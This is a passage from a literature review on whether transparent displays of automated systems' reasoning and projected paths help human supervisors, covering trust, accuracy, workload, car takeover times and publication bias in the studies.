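Supervisors most need to catch the system's mistakes, but a transparent display can raise their overall accuracy without helping them do that. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 missions and is right on 75. Without the display, people accept 60 of the 75 good recommendations and reject 15 of the 25 bad ones, so they choose correctly 75 times. With the display, they accept 69 good recommendations and still reject only 15 bad ones, so they choose correctly 84 times.

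*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. The system's recommendation was right 75% of the time. The more transparent display made the students more accurate and faster, and they reported less workload and more trust. Telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation had no overall benefit. Students relied less on the less confident advice, but they rejected more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

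The paper also describes two earlier experiments with similar tasks, in which transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and others, transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. That experiment is an important exception, because Short reported finding no study in which transparency significantly reduced accuracy.

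In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make their use of the advice more accurate, with or without extra transparency.

Transparency may be most useful when the automation is least reliable. Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, who used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some people also saw the data behind them. The data tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable, though Short describes this only as a trend. Airliners' autopilots are right far more than 90% of the time, so the average benefit in these laboratory tasks is probably larger than the benefit of a cockpit display on an ordinary flight. The average also gives little indication of how much a display would help on the rare flight when the autopilot is wrong.

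### Awareness and workload

Projected paths are most obviously meant to improve situation awareness, but only 12 of the 46 experiments in Rajabiyazdi's review measured it, compared with 38 that measured trust. In one of the more relevant experiments, van de Merwe's own, 34 ship navigators supervised an automated collision-avoidance system. Showing them the system's reasoning affected their awareness and performance but not their workload.

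The type of task may matter more to situation awareness than what people can see. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* compares seven factors that might influence awareness, and type of task had the strongest association. This could explain why similar displays helped navigators but overwhelmed people in a fishing game.

Workload fell for the students choosing vehicles, stayed the same for the navigators and rose in the fishing task. A display can reduce workload by saving people from having to find an explanation, or increase it by giving them more to read, and an average over many displays combines the two effects.

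### Reasons and forecasts

Most of this research can't isolate the effect of showing expected results. Experimenters often follow a three-level model in which the display shows the system's goals at the first level, adds its reasons at the second, and adds the expected results at the third. In the experiment with 131 students, the more transparent display added reasons and expected results together, so either could have produced the benefit.

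A US Army experiment did compare the levels. Soldiers trusted the system more when a display showed its current status and reasons, but not when the display also showed projected results. Their answers to factual questions showed no difference in awareness. Short cites another study in which trust rose most when people learned both how and why a system would react. For automated ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) finds that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust, and that most studies measure trust with questionnaires.

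A supervisor uses reasons and forecasts differently. "Slowing to 250 knots" is a reason that the crew descending toward New York can check at once against the airspeed scale and the controller's instruction. They can't tell from it whether they will reach 11,000 feet by CAMRN. A projected path predicts whether they will, but they can't fully check the prediction until they get there. A reason can also be right when the forecast is wrong, such as when the wind changes. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by giving some crews the reason, some the path, some both and some neither, and then making either the reason or the path wrong.

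Reviews of explainable artificial intelligence are even less closely related to cockpit displays. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, did a meta-analysis because earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether explanations improve performance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies and cautions that explanations don't increase trust in every situation. Only 18 of the 90 studies were mainly about interface design.

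### What changes a takeover time

In cars, the circumstances of a takeover can have a larger effect than the display. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis they cite found average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Data from four manufacturers' real cars gave a mean of 1.14 seconds, so simulator times may not apply on the road.

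Traffic can make a larger difference than distraction. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone in light traffic raised the time to 2.76. A path display that shortened the time by half a second would be worth having, but a reader comparing two studies could easily miss the improvement if one used busier roads.

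In another experiment, drivers took 2.10 seconds to respond when the car gave them five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds when it gave them seven. Liang and colleagues report that more warning time generally slows the response but improves the driving that follows, up to a point. A display that makes drivers slower may therefore be helping them to look before they steer.

Researchers have recommended takeover warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate from ten of these recommendations that drivers need about six seconds beyond the takeover time. But in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested, and two of those experiments tested only one length. The six-second figure therefore partly reflects what researchers chose to test.

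The choice of measure matters as much. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators of a good takeover and find no agreed standard. One study recommended allowing about 10 seconds for a takeover because that was safe and efficient, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A driver can stay further from a collision by braking abruptly, but that is uncomfortable, so a greater distance is not always an improvement. A researcher who takes many measures and reports only the favorable ones can make almost any display look good.

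### Small studies and missing results

Selective publication can greatly inflate a pooled effect when studies are small. Suppose a display's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and many laboratories each compare 20 people who use it with 20 who don't. An improvement must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, which happens about 8% of the time. If journals published only those results, the average published effect would be about 0.8, making a small benefit look large. Real publication is less selective, but the pooled effects for trust and errors are also around 0.8.

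Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting among the limitations of the 46 experiments, and had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality. Short quotes pooled figures that are not corrected for missing studies. Liang and colleagues chose not to calculate average effects, so their review avoids a falsely precise number but can't show how much unpublished results would change its findings.

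Novelty and short training are harder to correct for, because they can push results either way. A new display attracts attention and good ratings, which may fade. But people who have used it for only an hour may not have learned what it is good for, like the pilots at Langley who forgot the green line when they got busy. A review could compare the effects after one hour, one week and six months of use, but only if experimenters had run studies that long. Rajabiyazdi tried to classify the transparency experiments on six dimensions and found that the literature had no information on three of them, including how skillfully the experimenters had introduced the display to its users.
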